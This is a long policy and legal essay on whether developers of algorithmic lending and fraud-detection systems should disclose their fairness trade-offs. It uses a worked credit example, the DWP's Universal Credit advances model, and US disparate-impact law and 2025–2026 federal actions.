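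de Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concludes that only oversight bodies should get full transparency, at least for now. A regulator that can demand evidence and impose penalties may well discipline a developer more effectively than the public can. But regulators also overlook things. As the engineer interviewed by Black and colleagues suggested, they may be content with tests for race and sex. Publication would let people from other protected groups notice that nobody had tested for them.

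### Learning from other developers' choices

Lenders have little to guide them when they decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. If they published their choices, a newcomer could see, for example, that one lender gave up 0.4 points of accuracy to reach a ratio of 0.80, while another used different data to reach 0.84 with no loss of accuracy. The newcomer could then try the second approach. Cofone and Strandburg count such improvements among the benefits of disclosure, though they recognise that competitors may free-ride.

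But a value that works well in one setting may not suit another. Wu and colleagues argue that each definition of fairness should fit a specific problem and its history. In their view, a university in the American South that discriminated against Black students until the 1970s should not use the same admissions model as a historically Black college. Penalty weights are even harder to compare. Publication could also entrench a poor standard. If most lenders reported that they accept no loss of accuracy, a lender willing to give up one point might decide against it.

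Most of what others can reuse is the method: how many alternatives a lender tried, where it found better data, and how it estimated whether the people it refused would have repaid. The results are also easier to compare than the settings if lenders report them in common units, such as approvals gained and correct decisions lost. For others to benefit, this information has to circulate widely, but the firms don't have to be named. A regulator could collect the results from every lender and publish them anonymously.

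### Is a private record enough?

Bambauer and Zarsky offer developers a standard that seems to need no publication. They imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether defendants would be dangerous if released before trial. The first is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. The second has equal error rates across groups but makes slightly more errors for everyone. The third matches the first's accuracy and the second's equal error rates, but it needs more sensitive personal data. The official frameworks do not specify which tool is fairest, yet a critic could attack any of the three tools as unfair.

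They answer that, where the law doesn't set the priority, almost any conscientious and well-considered trade-off should count as "fair enough". But the system must not have needless flaws, meaning ones the developer could fix without significantly worsening some other aspect of fairness. By this standard, the lender could defend its unadjusted rule, a ratio of 0.80, or full parity, as long as it had thought the choice through. It could not defend reaching parity by refusing medium scorers from group A, because it could reach parity another way with less loss of accuracy.

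Bambauer and Zarsky ask firms to document their choices and the reasons for them, but their standard does not require firms to publish that record. They reserve "radical transparency" for special schemes in which the government shields a company from legal risk in return, and they cite a similar programme in Utah.

However, a record that nobody outside the firm reads would not be enough. An outsider can't tell whether a trade-off was well considered, or whether a flaw was needless, without seeing the alternatives. If only the developer can check, "fair enough" means little more than that the developer is satisfied. The standard therefore needs at least one competent outside reader, who could be a regulator or an independent auditor.

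They expect documented choices to teach developers, regulators and the public to tolerate nuance, but the public can't learn from documents it never sees. They also think the public is not ready for a company to admit that it knowingly accepted more errors for one group. They may be right, but keeping such choices private is unlikely to make the public more ready.

### Do the arguments apply to accuracy and profit?

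A lender that sets its fairness penalty to zero exercises the same power over applicants as one that doesn't. Hertweck and colleagues, Loi and colleagues, and Balashankar and Lees all hold that leaving the question of fairness unanswered is still a choice. Bambauer and Zarsky go further and treat accuracy as a form of fairness, since an inaccurate system can treat similar people differently. On that view, a developer who puts accuracy first has taken a moral position and can't present it as neutral.

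Choices made for profit can matter even more. Suppose a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns. Lending is then profitable when an applicant's chance of repaying is above two-thirds, so the lender approves high and medium scorers, as before. If a default costs three times as much as a repaid loan earns, the threshold rises to three-quarters, and the lender approves only high scorers. It makes 500 loans in group A and 300 in group B. The impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.60, and the share of correct decisions falls from 75% to 63%. Full parity would have lowered accuracy by only two points. Nobody at the lender would call the assumed cost of a default a fairness parameter, yet changing it affects group B far more than raising the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.80 did.

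All four arguments apply to these choices, and two apply more strongly. Applicants are less likely to know about a choice when the developer never adjusted anything. The worry that developers do too little applies most clearly to developers who never looked for a fairer model.

If a lender sets a lower cut-off for group B, it approves some people in that group while refusing people in group A with the same score. Those refused can complain that the lender treated them differently because of their group, which they couldn't do if everyone faced the same cut-off. This is a good reason to expect a careful explanation of group-specific rules, but a lender with a single cut-off should still explain why it chose that cut-off.

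A duty to disclose only fairness adjustments would also discourage developers from making them. A developer could avoid the duty by making no adjustment, so firms that tried to reduce disparities would face public criticism while the others escaped it. To prevent this, the duty would have to cover every developer of a consequential system, including those that set the adjustment to zero.

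## Would publication invite gaming, copying or misunderstanding?

A firm can accept that it owes people an explanation and still have practical reasons not to publish one. Applicants might use it to cheat, rivals might copy it, and the public might misread it. Developers might stop correcting for bias if they had to announce each correction. These risks depend on what the developer publishes, and a fairness parameter is usually less sensitive than the rest of the system.

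### What could an applicant do with it?

Some details are worth hiding. Suppose the lender's score rewards applicants who hold $2,000 in savings on the day they apply. Anyone who knew this could borrow the money from a relative, apply for the loan and return the money the next day. Their score would rise, but they would be no more likely to repay.

Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as behaviour of this kind, which makes people look more eligible than they are. They don't count correcting a system's mistake or becoming better qualified, for example by taking a course in software that a job requires. In their view, a disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold:

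1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that applicants can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves their result without making them more eligible in reality.

The savings rule meets all four. A penalty weight or a target ratio fails the second, because applicants can't change it. A low scorer in group B who learns that the lender aims for a ratio of 0.80 could at most work out that she has a 10% chance of approval, and she still wouldn't know how to improve it. Applicants who learn the cut-off score can see how many more points they need, but that helps only if they also know which inputs raise the score.

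*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) concludes that people can game a system only in a narrow range of situations, even when its developer discloses a lot. Secrecy also doesn't prevent gaming. In one case the paper cites, Uber drivers worked together through online forums to game the company's software, and Uber kept changing it to close the loopholes.

One exception involves fairness adjustments directly. Under the lender's parity rule, a low scorer has a 50% chance of approval in group B and none in group A, so low scorers in group A have a reason to claim membership of group B. If 50 of them succeeded, 450 people would compete for the 200 extra loans, and about 22 of those loans would go to members of group A. Cofone and Strandburg cite research finding that some people misrepresent such traits to benefit from fairness techniques, but also work suggesting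 that fairness measures can reduce the incentive to manipulate a system.

An applicant who wants to lie about group membership needs to know only which group the lender favours, so hiding the exact ratio gives little protection. Checking applicants' claims would protect the lender better. A false claim also has no effect if the developer applied the fairness penalty during training and the finished model doesn't use group membership as an input.

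Disclosure is harder to justify in fraud detection. Someone who knows how a system scores claims, and what score triggers a check, can adjust a false claim until it scores just below that threshold. If an agency sets a different threshold for each group, those thresholds are fairness parameters, and the agency has good reason to keep them confidential.

### The DWP's fairness analyses

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has cited gaming as a reason to hide how its fraud model treats different groups. The model estimates the probability that a request for an advance on Universal Credit, a state benefit, is fraudulent. New claimants can request an advance if they need money before their first payment. The model refers high-risk requests to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay.

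In February 2024, DWP analysed whether the model treated some groups differently. It later released the analysis, with parts blacked out, to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the released version showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The redactions hid which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly, how it treated different nationalities, and whether disabled people did better or worse than others. Officials said they had hidden these details to stop people gaming the system.

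DWP's annual report for 2023–24 mentioned a fairness analysis but did not publish the results. Public Law Project complained about this in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. After criticism from a committee of MPs, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias. In *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, Public Law Project welcomed the promise as a first step.

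DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), released in July, is a fairness assessment covering requests for advances made between April 2024 and March 2025. It gives the kind of figures that DWP had previously hidden. A referral counts as correct if staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Relative rate of referral | Relative share of referrals that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
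| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and said it would retrain the model.

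A fraudster might use the row on illness by reporting a false illness in the hope of avoiding a check. A gang with a stock of stolen identities could favour the age groups that the model refers least. Cofone and Strandburg's claim that publishing outcomes and error rates by group poses no gaming risk at all therefore seems too strong for fraud detection. But the table doesn't show that reporting an illness lowers anyone's risk score, because people who report one may differ from other claimants in many ways.

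DWP had a chance to present evidence of such gaming in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), a related First-tier Tribunal case about its data protection assessments, which describe how its anti-fraud systems handle personal data. DWP cited two frauds in which gangs had used stolen identities or forged documents. One gang resubmitted rejected claims until DWP paid them, and its false claims totalled £53.9 million. Nobody suggested that either gang had used knowledge of how DWP processed data. One DWP witness knew of several suspected attempts to obtain information about its systems for criminal purposes. Another could not say whether the information criminals exchanged included anything about those systems that wasn't already public.

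The First-tier Tribunal also heard evidence in private and let DWP withhold parts of the assessments. It reasoned that criminals change their behaviour when they know where the authorities are looking, just as a thief avoids an area with security cameras. But it noted that most of the withheld text did not concern bias or protected groups. The ruling supports secrecy about how DWP detects fraud, but it gives little reason to hide fairness results.

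The amount of money at risk also matters. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a DWP letter saying that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Even if publication had made the model useless, the direct loss would have been less than £1.7 million a year. (DWP says that its wider improvements in fraud control have indirectly prevented much larger losses, which this figure leaves out.)

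### What DWP still keeps back

DWP has published two fairness rules that its staff chose. It calls a disparity "notable" if the ratio falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, and it treats a disparity as a good outcome if the referral ratio and the correct-referral ratio point in the same direction. Publishing these rules gives claimants nothing to exploit, but it does let critics challenge the second one.

DWP judged the model's result for couples good because the model referred them less often than single claimants and those referrals were less often correct. But referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often. If more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, the model wrongly referred a larger share of couples' requests than of single claimants'. Nobody outside DWP can tell whether it did, because the assessment gives only ratios between groups, not the underlying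 percentages.

DWP has sensibly not published the risk score that triggers a referral. In December 2025, it added the model to the government's public register of algorithms. It withheld 17 fields from the entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, under a legal exemption for information that could hinder the prevention or detection of crime. These fields include the model's architecture, how often DWP uses it, and how well the training data represent claimants. The information about training data would help outsiders look for bias and would be of very little use to a fraudster.

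DWP has discussed classified information about the model with the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK. The IMA reports in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. Yet the model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals. The IMA's findings and this figure could both be true, since other inputs may be linked to nationality and the figure covers all foreign nationals, not only EU citizens. But the public can't check the IMA's findings without access to the classified information.

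Publication has also been limited to one model. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* cites internal documents showing disparities in several pilot tools as well. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records an exchange from October 2026 in which an MP asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. DWP answered that it doesn't use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. The following month, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose which existing claims to review.

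### What could a rival copy?

A rival that learns the lender's target ratio can adopt the same target but still has to work out how to reach it. A penalty weight is even less useful to a rival, because its effect depends on the formula and the inputs. HireVue's staff have already published their formula and a list of β values worth trying, the parts a competitor could most easily reuse, so disclosing the value the company finally chose would add little.

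Other parts of a full account are more valuable to a rival. The lender's second model used bank-account records to reach a ratio of 0.84 with no loss of accuracy, and a rival that knew this could skip much of the search. The cost that a lender assigns to a default might also reveal something about its profit margins. The lender could publish the ratio and the loss of accuracy, and show the rest only to a regulator.

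Cofone and Strandburg argue that trade secrecy benefits society only where a firm couldn't otherwise recover the cost of its innovation. Firms can often recover it by being first to market, patenting their inventions, or contracting with the government. A public agency that builds its own system has no competitors. Even so, New York City officials have cited trade secrecy and the risk of gaming as reasons for not telling families how the school admissions lottery works.

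Firms can also claim trade secrecy to protect themselves from criticism. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan point out in *Trade Secrecy’s Information Paradox* that such a claim can stop journalists and watchdogs from learning whether a firm is behaving in a biased way. A regulator therefore needs some way to check whether the claim is well founded.

### Cofone and Strandburg's test

Cofone and Strandburg propose using a system's errors to decide how much secrecy its developer deserves. Their principal-agent test has four steps:

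1. For any system that makes important decisions, the developer calculates an *error profile*, which shows how often the system wrongly refuses people and how often it wrongly approves them, overall and in each group. The deployer publishes this and each group's share of favourable decisions.
2. If both kinds of error are rare in every group, there is little reason to suspect the developer, and a claim of trade secrecy is at its most plausible. If both are common, there is little innovation to protect or accuracy to lose through gaming, so the developer should usually disclose a lot.
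3. For systems in between, the decision-maker has to justify any large difference between groups or between the two kinds of error. Some differences are easy to justify. Wrongly denying food stamps to a hungry family does more harm than wrongly granting them to a family that could manage without.
4. If the justification is inadequate, the decision-maker has to disclose more, in stages. Details that applicants could exploit or rivals could copy may go only to an auditor, a government agency or a court.

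The lender in the worked example falls in the middle category.

| Rule | Would-be repayers refused (A / B) | Would-be defaulters approved (A / B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High and medium scorers only | 10.8% / 25.0% | 53.8% / 33.3% |
| Parity in approvals | 10.8% / 12.5% | 53.8% / 66.7% |

With no adjustment, among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses members of group B more than twice as often as members of group A. The difference arises because more members of group B have low scores. The lender used the same cut-off for everyone, and its scores were equally reliable in both groups. Cofone and Strandburg would still treat the difference as a strong sign that the lender has neglected the public interest. The parity rule also leaves a difference between the groups, mostly in how often the lender approves applicants who would default.

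The test will therefore flag many careful developers as well as careless ones. That is tolerable if the only immediate consequence is a request for an explanation and the developer can rebut the suspicion. The lender would have to say whether it chose a single cut-off and made no adjustment, or adjusted the rule to reach parity. Either answer discloses the fairness parameter, so the test would usually reveal that choice without requiring the lender to publish its inputs or code.

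Error profiles also have gaps. A lender, for example, doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that developers can estimate the missing figures and explain their method, and that a developer with no estimate shouldn't be using the system for important decisions. They also warn that auditors and agencies have their own interests, so limiting disclosure to them doesn't remove the problem of trust.

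### Would the public understand it?

Some fairness measures are hard to follow. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) used online surveys to test whether lay people understood three of them. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) describes the surveys' design. The first survey asked 147 people about equal approval rates in scenarios involving hiring, an art project and an employee award. The second gave 349 people a hiring scenario and tested equal approval rates, equal error rates for qualified applicants, and *equalized odds*, which requires equal error rates for qualified applicants and for unqualified ones.

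Non-experts found equalized odds hard to understand. Yet in other studies that *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* reviews, participants viewed it favourably for recruitment and slightly preferred it for assessing the risk of child maltreatment. A developer could replace the technical term with numbers of people, such as "we refuse 25 in every 100 people in group B who would have repaid".

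A correct figure can also mislead. In the DWP table, people aged 66 and over were referred at 49 times the rate of the comparison group, which would make an alarming headline. But they made up only 0.1% of the requests, and most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit. DWP published the figure with that warning beside it, which seems better than hiding it.

People who understand a trade-off may still disagree with the developer's choice. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) found that equal approval rates came closest to participants' idea of fairness, but that participants cared more about accuracy when the stakes were high. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants generally preferred the most accurate option to the fairer one, except in a scenario about jobs. When the choice was between fairness and privacy, they put fairness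 first in the scenarios about prison and jobs. A lender that gives up accuracy for equality may therefore face more public opposition than an employer that does the same.

### Backlash and stigma

Reactions can be harsher when people learn that a system favours a group. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people rated an "affirmative" algorithm, one that favours a disadvantaged group, 0.85 points lower than a control for fairness and 0.59 points lower for trust (standard error 0.19 for both). It scored only 0.25 points higher for fairness than an openly discriminatory algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. An algorithm presented as fair scored about two points higher than the affirmative one.

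This is the best evidence here for expecting a backlash, though averages can conceal disagreement between political or racial groups. It also suggests that wording matters. The lender could truthfully describe its parity rule as "equal approval rates" or as "a lower bar for group B", and the two descriptions might get very different reactions. If disclosure lowers trust, loan officers might also override the system's recommendations and undo the adjustment, but trust ratings can't show whether they would.

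Publication might also stigmatize the people who appear to benefit. At parity, 82.5% of approved borrowers in group A repay, compared with 70% in group B. An observer who knew this might doubt every approved borrower in group B, even though 600 of the 800 would have got a loan without the adjustment. With the smaller adjustment, 600 of the 640 approved borrowers would have got one anyway.

Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent this stigma, because people may suspect an adjustment anyway and overestimate its size. Publishing the number of approvals that depended on the adjustment would give them a correct figure. It is unclear whether this would reduce the stigma, because the experiments on affirmative algorithms measured attitudes to the software, not to the people it helped.

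### Would developers stop correcting for bias?

The most worrying objection is that publication could make systems less fair. A duty to disclose only adjustments would give developers a reason not to make any. Even a broader duty might lead some to stop testing for bias so that they have nothing to report, and fear of lawsuits could give them another reason to avoid disclosure.

DWP made a similar argument to the First-tier Tribunal, saying that officials who feared disclosure would put less detail into future data protection assessments. The tribunal replied that writing less to avoid accountability would be inappropriate. That is fair, but it doesn't rule out officials doing so. DWP's prediction isn't strong evidence that they would, since DWP was trying to keep the documents secret.

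DWP's next steps are weak evidence to the contrary. When it published its 2025 fairness assessment, it also committed to retraining the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. According to its register entry, DWP retrains the model if an assessment finds statistical disparities. Publication evidently didn't stop it from publicly promising corrections. But DWP was under pressure from Parliament and campaigners, and a private lender that could quietly drop its adjustments might respond differently.

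The assessment also shows how a developer could avoid reporting awkward findings by collecting poor data. DWP tested only one legally protected trait, age, because fewer than 70% of the claimants referred by the model had given usable answers to its equality questions. The 70% threshold may be statistically sound, and the earlier analysis had also left out race and sex.

Better evidence would come from comparing developers before and after a duty to publish took effect, with similar developers not subject to it as a control. The effect would probably be smaller if the duty covered every lender, because a lender that dropped its adjustment would have to publish an impact ratio of 0.75 and explain why it had stopped aiming for 0.80.

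## Can disclosing a fairness adjustment create legal liability?

Publishing a fairness adjustment can give a refused applicant the evidence for a lawsuit, though it doesn't make a lawful adjustment unlawful. In the United States, that evidence can support either of two opposing claims. Applicants can sue over a rule that treats groups differently, which is a risk for a lender that adjusts for fairness. They can also sue over a rule that treats everyone alike but harms one group more, and a lender risks this claim if it found an adjustment that would have cost it little and rejected it.

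### Three legal concepts

*Disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a protected trait. A claimant must prove that the trait was a reason for the decision, but good intentions are generally not a defence.

*Disparate impact* is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. For example, a requirement that employees lift 100 pounds may exclude more women than men, so it is unlawful unless the employer can show a business need for it (Parsons Behle, *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress later wrote it into employment law (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026).

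A *less discriminatory alternative* is another model or rule that serves the same legitimate need with a smaller disparity. It matters at the last step of a disparate-impact case:

1. The claimant shows that a particular rule causes a significant disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the rule serves a legitimate need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative would have met the need with less disparity. In employment cases, the claimant must also show that the employer refused to adopt it.

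### How one publication could support either claim

Suppose groups A and B are racial groups, and the lender publishes its parity rule. Under that rule, half the low scorers in group B get a loan and none in group A do, although low scorers in both groups are equally likely to repay. A refused applicant in group A would normally have to infer the lender's motive from statistics, but here the lender has announced that group membership decided the outcome.

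If the lender instead makes no adjustment and publishes the options it considered, a refused applicant in group B can use the impact ratio of 0.75 for the first step of a disparate-impact case. The lender can reply that its score predicts repayment. The applicant can then point to the lender's second model, which was built from bank-account records and is equally accurate.

Some of the other options would help the applicant much less.

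| Option | Does the decision depend on the applicant's group? | Impact ratio | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | No | 0.75 | 75.0% |
| Approve 40 low scorers from B | Yes | 0.80 | 74.6% |
| Approve one in six low scorers, by lottery | No | 0.80 | 74.0% |
| Use the second model | No | 0.84 | 75.0% |

Approving 40 low scorers from group B loses only 8 correct decisions, but an applicant who proposed it would be faulting the lender for not taking a step that people in group A could sue over. The lottery avoids that problem. It approves about 33 low scorers from group A and 67 from group B. It loses more correct decisions, 20, because a third of the extra loans go to group A, which already has more approvals. Courts have not settled how much accuracy an alternative can lose before a lender may reject it, and the online lender Upstart and its outside monitor disagreed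 on this question.

Wilms and Heitz found that the best trade-offs rely on group-specific thresholds, which are also the adjustments most exposed to a disparate-treatment claim. A published trade-off curve could therefore make it look as if a lender had rejected lawful options when it had not. The lender can reduce this risk by marking which points on the curve depend on knowing an applicant's group.

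### Changing scores and choosing models

US employment law explicitly bans some adjustments. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which referred job-seekers to employers, ranked people's test results against those of their own racial group. Congress banned this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that published separate cut-offs for men and women on a hiring test would be close to admitting a violation.

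The ban doesn't cover credit, and it is unclear how it applies to a fairness penalty used in training. HireVue's staff described a method that changes the weight of each input but scores every candidate with the same formula. A critic could argue that the developer altered the results because of race. The developer could answer that belonging to another group would not have changed any candidate's score.

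*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) concerned a change made after the test. New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of the 43 white candidates and 6 of the 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters, five to four. It held that discarding the exam results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The results showed a large racial disparity, but the city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. The majority also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design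 it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

A developer that compares models before release is therefore in a better legal position than one that rescores people who already have their results. Disclosure can support the developer's defence as well as a claim against it. A dated record could help prove that the comparison took place before release, and a record showing that a fairer model was equally accurate is the kind of evidence New Haven lacked.

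The Supreme Court's ruling in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made group-specific adjustments harder to defend. It struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that considered individual applicants' race. The Court objected, among other things, that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure and that an advantage for some applicants was a disadvantage for others. A published target ratio of 0.80 would be easy to measure, but it could look like racial balancing, which the Court also rejected as a goal. The ruling covered university admissions, but Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) reports that the main federal regulator of consumer credit has since cited it to justify restrictions on for-profit lending programmes reserved for particular groups.

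Before the Harvard ruling, some scholars argued that developers may take race into account when they design a model. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), argues that many steps to remove bias, such as correcting unrepresentative data, are not disparate treatment and so need no special justification. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that using a protected trait to decide which other traits a model should rely on is not necessarily unlawful.

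A later case gives their view some support. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, a federal appeals court in 2023 upheld the admissions policy of a selective Virginia high school. The officials who ran admissions did not know applicants' race, though the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

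The lender's second model resembles that policy. Everyone faces the same cut-off, and no applicant's result depends on their own race, so choosing this model is considerably safer than setting separate thresholds. An opponent could still argue that the lender picked it for its racial results. The lender's position would be stronger if it could show that it had also compared the models on accuracy and that the one it chose was no less accurate.

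### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing disparate-impact rules. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the credit regulator that cited the Harvard ruling, removed the "effects test" from its rules. The test had been there since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted the change as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

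The Justice Department went further for employment on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal rules on disparate impact in hiring were unconstitutional (Religion Clause, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). The opinion doesn't change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

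The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, then gave up disparate-impact claims "in any context" in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. The FTC argues that businesses can reliably avoid such claims only by balancing their results by race, which it considers discrimination in itself. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in *Ricci* that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". The FTC will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases.

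For now, federal agencies are therefore much more likely to pursue a lender for a group-specific threshold than for a fairer model it rejected. The second risk has shrunk, but it remains because disparate-impact liability survives in housing law, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, as Mondaq notes. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey are among the states with strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Courts may also reject the CFPB's reading of the credit statute, or a later administration may restore the old rule. Lenders that relied on the new rule in good faith would then have a statutory defence, but not against claims under housing or state law.

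The FTC also criticises how lenders and regulators measure disparities. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC calls this method "dodgy" and lists the four-fifths rule among other suspect measures. A lender that published a ratio of 0.75 without explaining that it had estimated applicants' race would give claimants a figure that looked more certain than it was.

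### When failing to disclose is the alleged offence

Another federal initiative gives developers a reason to disclose their adjustments. In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain how its powers against deception could override state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the order named Colorado's AI law as an example. On 1 July 2026, the FTC's two commissioners approved a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and invited comments until the end of that month.

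The FTC's argument has four steps:

1. Companies market AI systems as giving the best answers that the technology allows.
2. Consumers therefore expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards another goal, without saying so, probably deceives them.
4. A state law that requires such steering may conflict with federal law and, to that extent, have no force.

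Mistakes alone would not break the law, and a clear disclosure could prevent deception. But it would have to be prominent and persistent, and boilerplate is unlikely to suffice. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* adds that the FTC gives little guidance on what would be enough.

If a developer adjusts scores by group without disclosing it, the FTC could accuse it of deception, but if it discloses the adjustment, an applicant could use the disclosure to prove disparate treatment. Switching to the second model avoids both problems, because the lender gives up no accuracy. The deception theory also fits a vendor better than a lender, because a bank that buys a credit score may well expect it to be as accurate as possible, whereas a loan applicant never asked the system for anything.

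Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three advocacy groups, told the FTC that there is no "unaltered" model for developers to return to, since people make choices at every stage. They also argued that mandatory disclaimers would be compelled speech. Their first objection is strongest for chatbots. They accept that accuracy is easy to understand when a classifier has labelled data and a clear right answer. A credit score comes fairly close to this, except that outcomes are missing for refused applicants.

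Disclosure also matters under Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers large language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not build ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless users ask for them or can readily see them, and vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. The three groups point out that the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among objectionable ideas, though they accept that the government may have wide freedom over what it buys. The order doesn't cover traditional credit scores, but it could cover a tool that uses a language model to rank job applicants if a federal agency bought it. The vendor would then have to consider how officials might read its account of any fairness instructions.

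### xAI v. Weiser

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It wanted to block the state's 2024 AI law, which would have required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* counts six constitutional claims. Besides free speech and equal protection, xAI argued that the law was too vague and burdened business in other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

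xAI's main free-speech claim is that Colorado's law would compel speech. The company argues that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force it to change its training data and the model's instructions to suit the state's views, JURIST reports in *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) quotes the company accusing the state of trying to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems.

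Colorado has not had to answer this in court, because the judge suspended the deadlines. It could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring will require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", but that this hardly makes it a law about speech. On that reasoning, a state that regulates who gets a loan is regulating conduct, even if software makes the decision. This argument is stronger for a credit score than for a chatbot that writes about politics. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, which oppose the administration's AI policy, also rely on xAI's premise that design choices are protected expression, in their case to attack the FTC's proposal.

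A law requiring developers to publish their fairness parameters would raise a question about compelled speech. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments have had some freedom to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. They have less freedom to make businesses state opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

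A duty to publish approval and error rates looks closer to the first kind of disclosure, while a duty to explain why 0.80 is a fair ratio looks closer to the second. This is a difficulty for the argument from public justification, under which developers should give their moral reasons as well as their figures. A legislature could lower the risk by requiring developers to publish the figures and leaving the defence of them voluntary.

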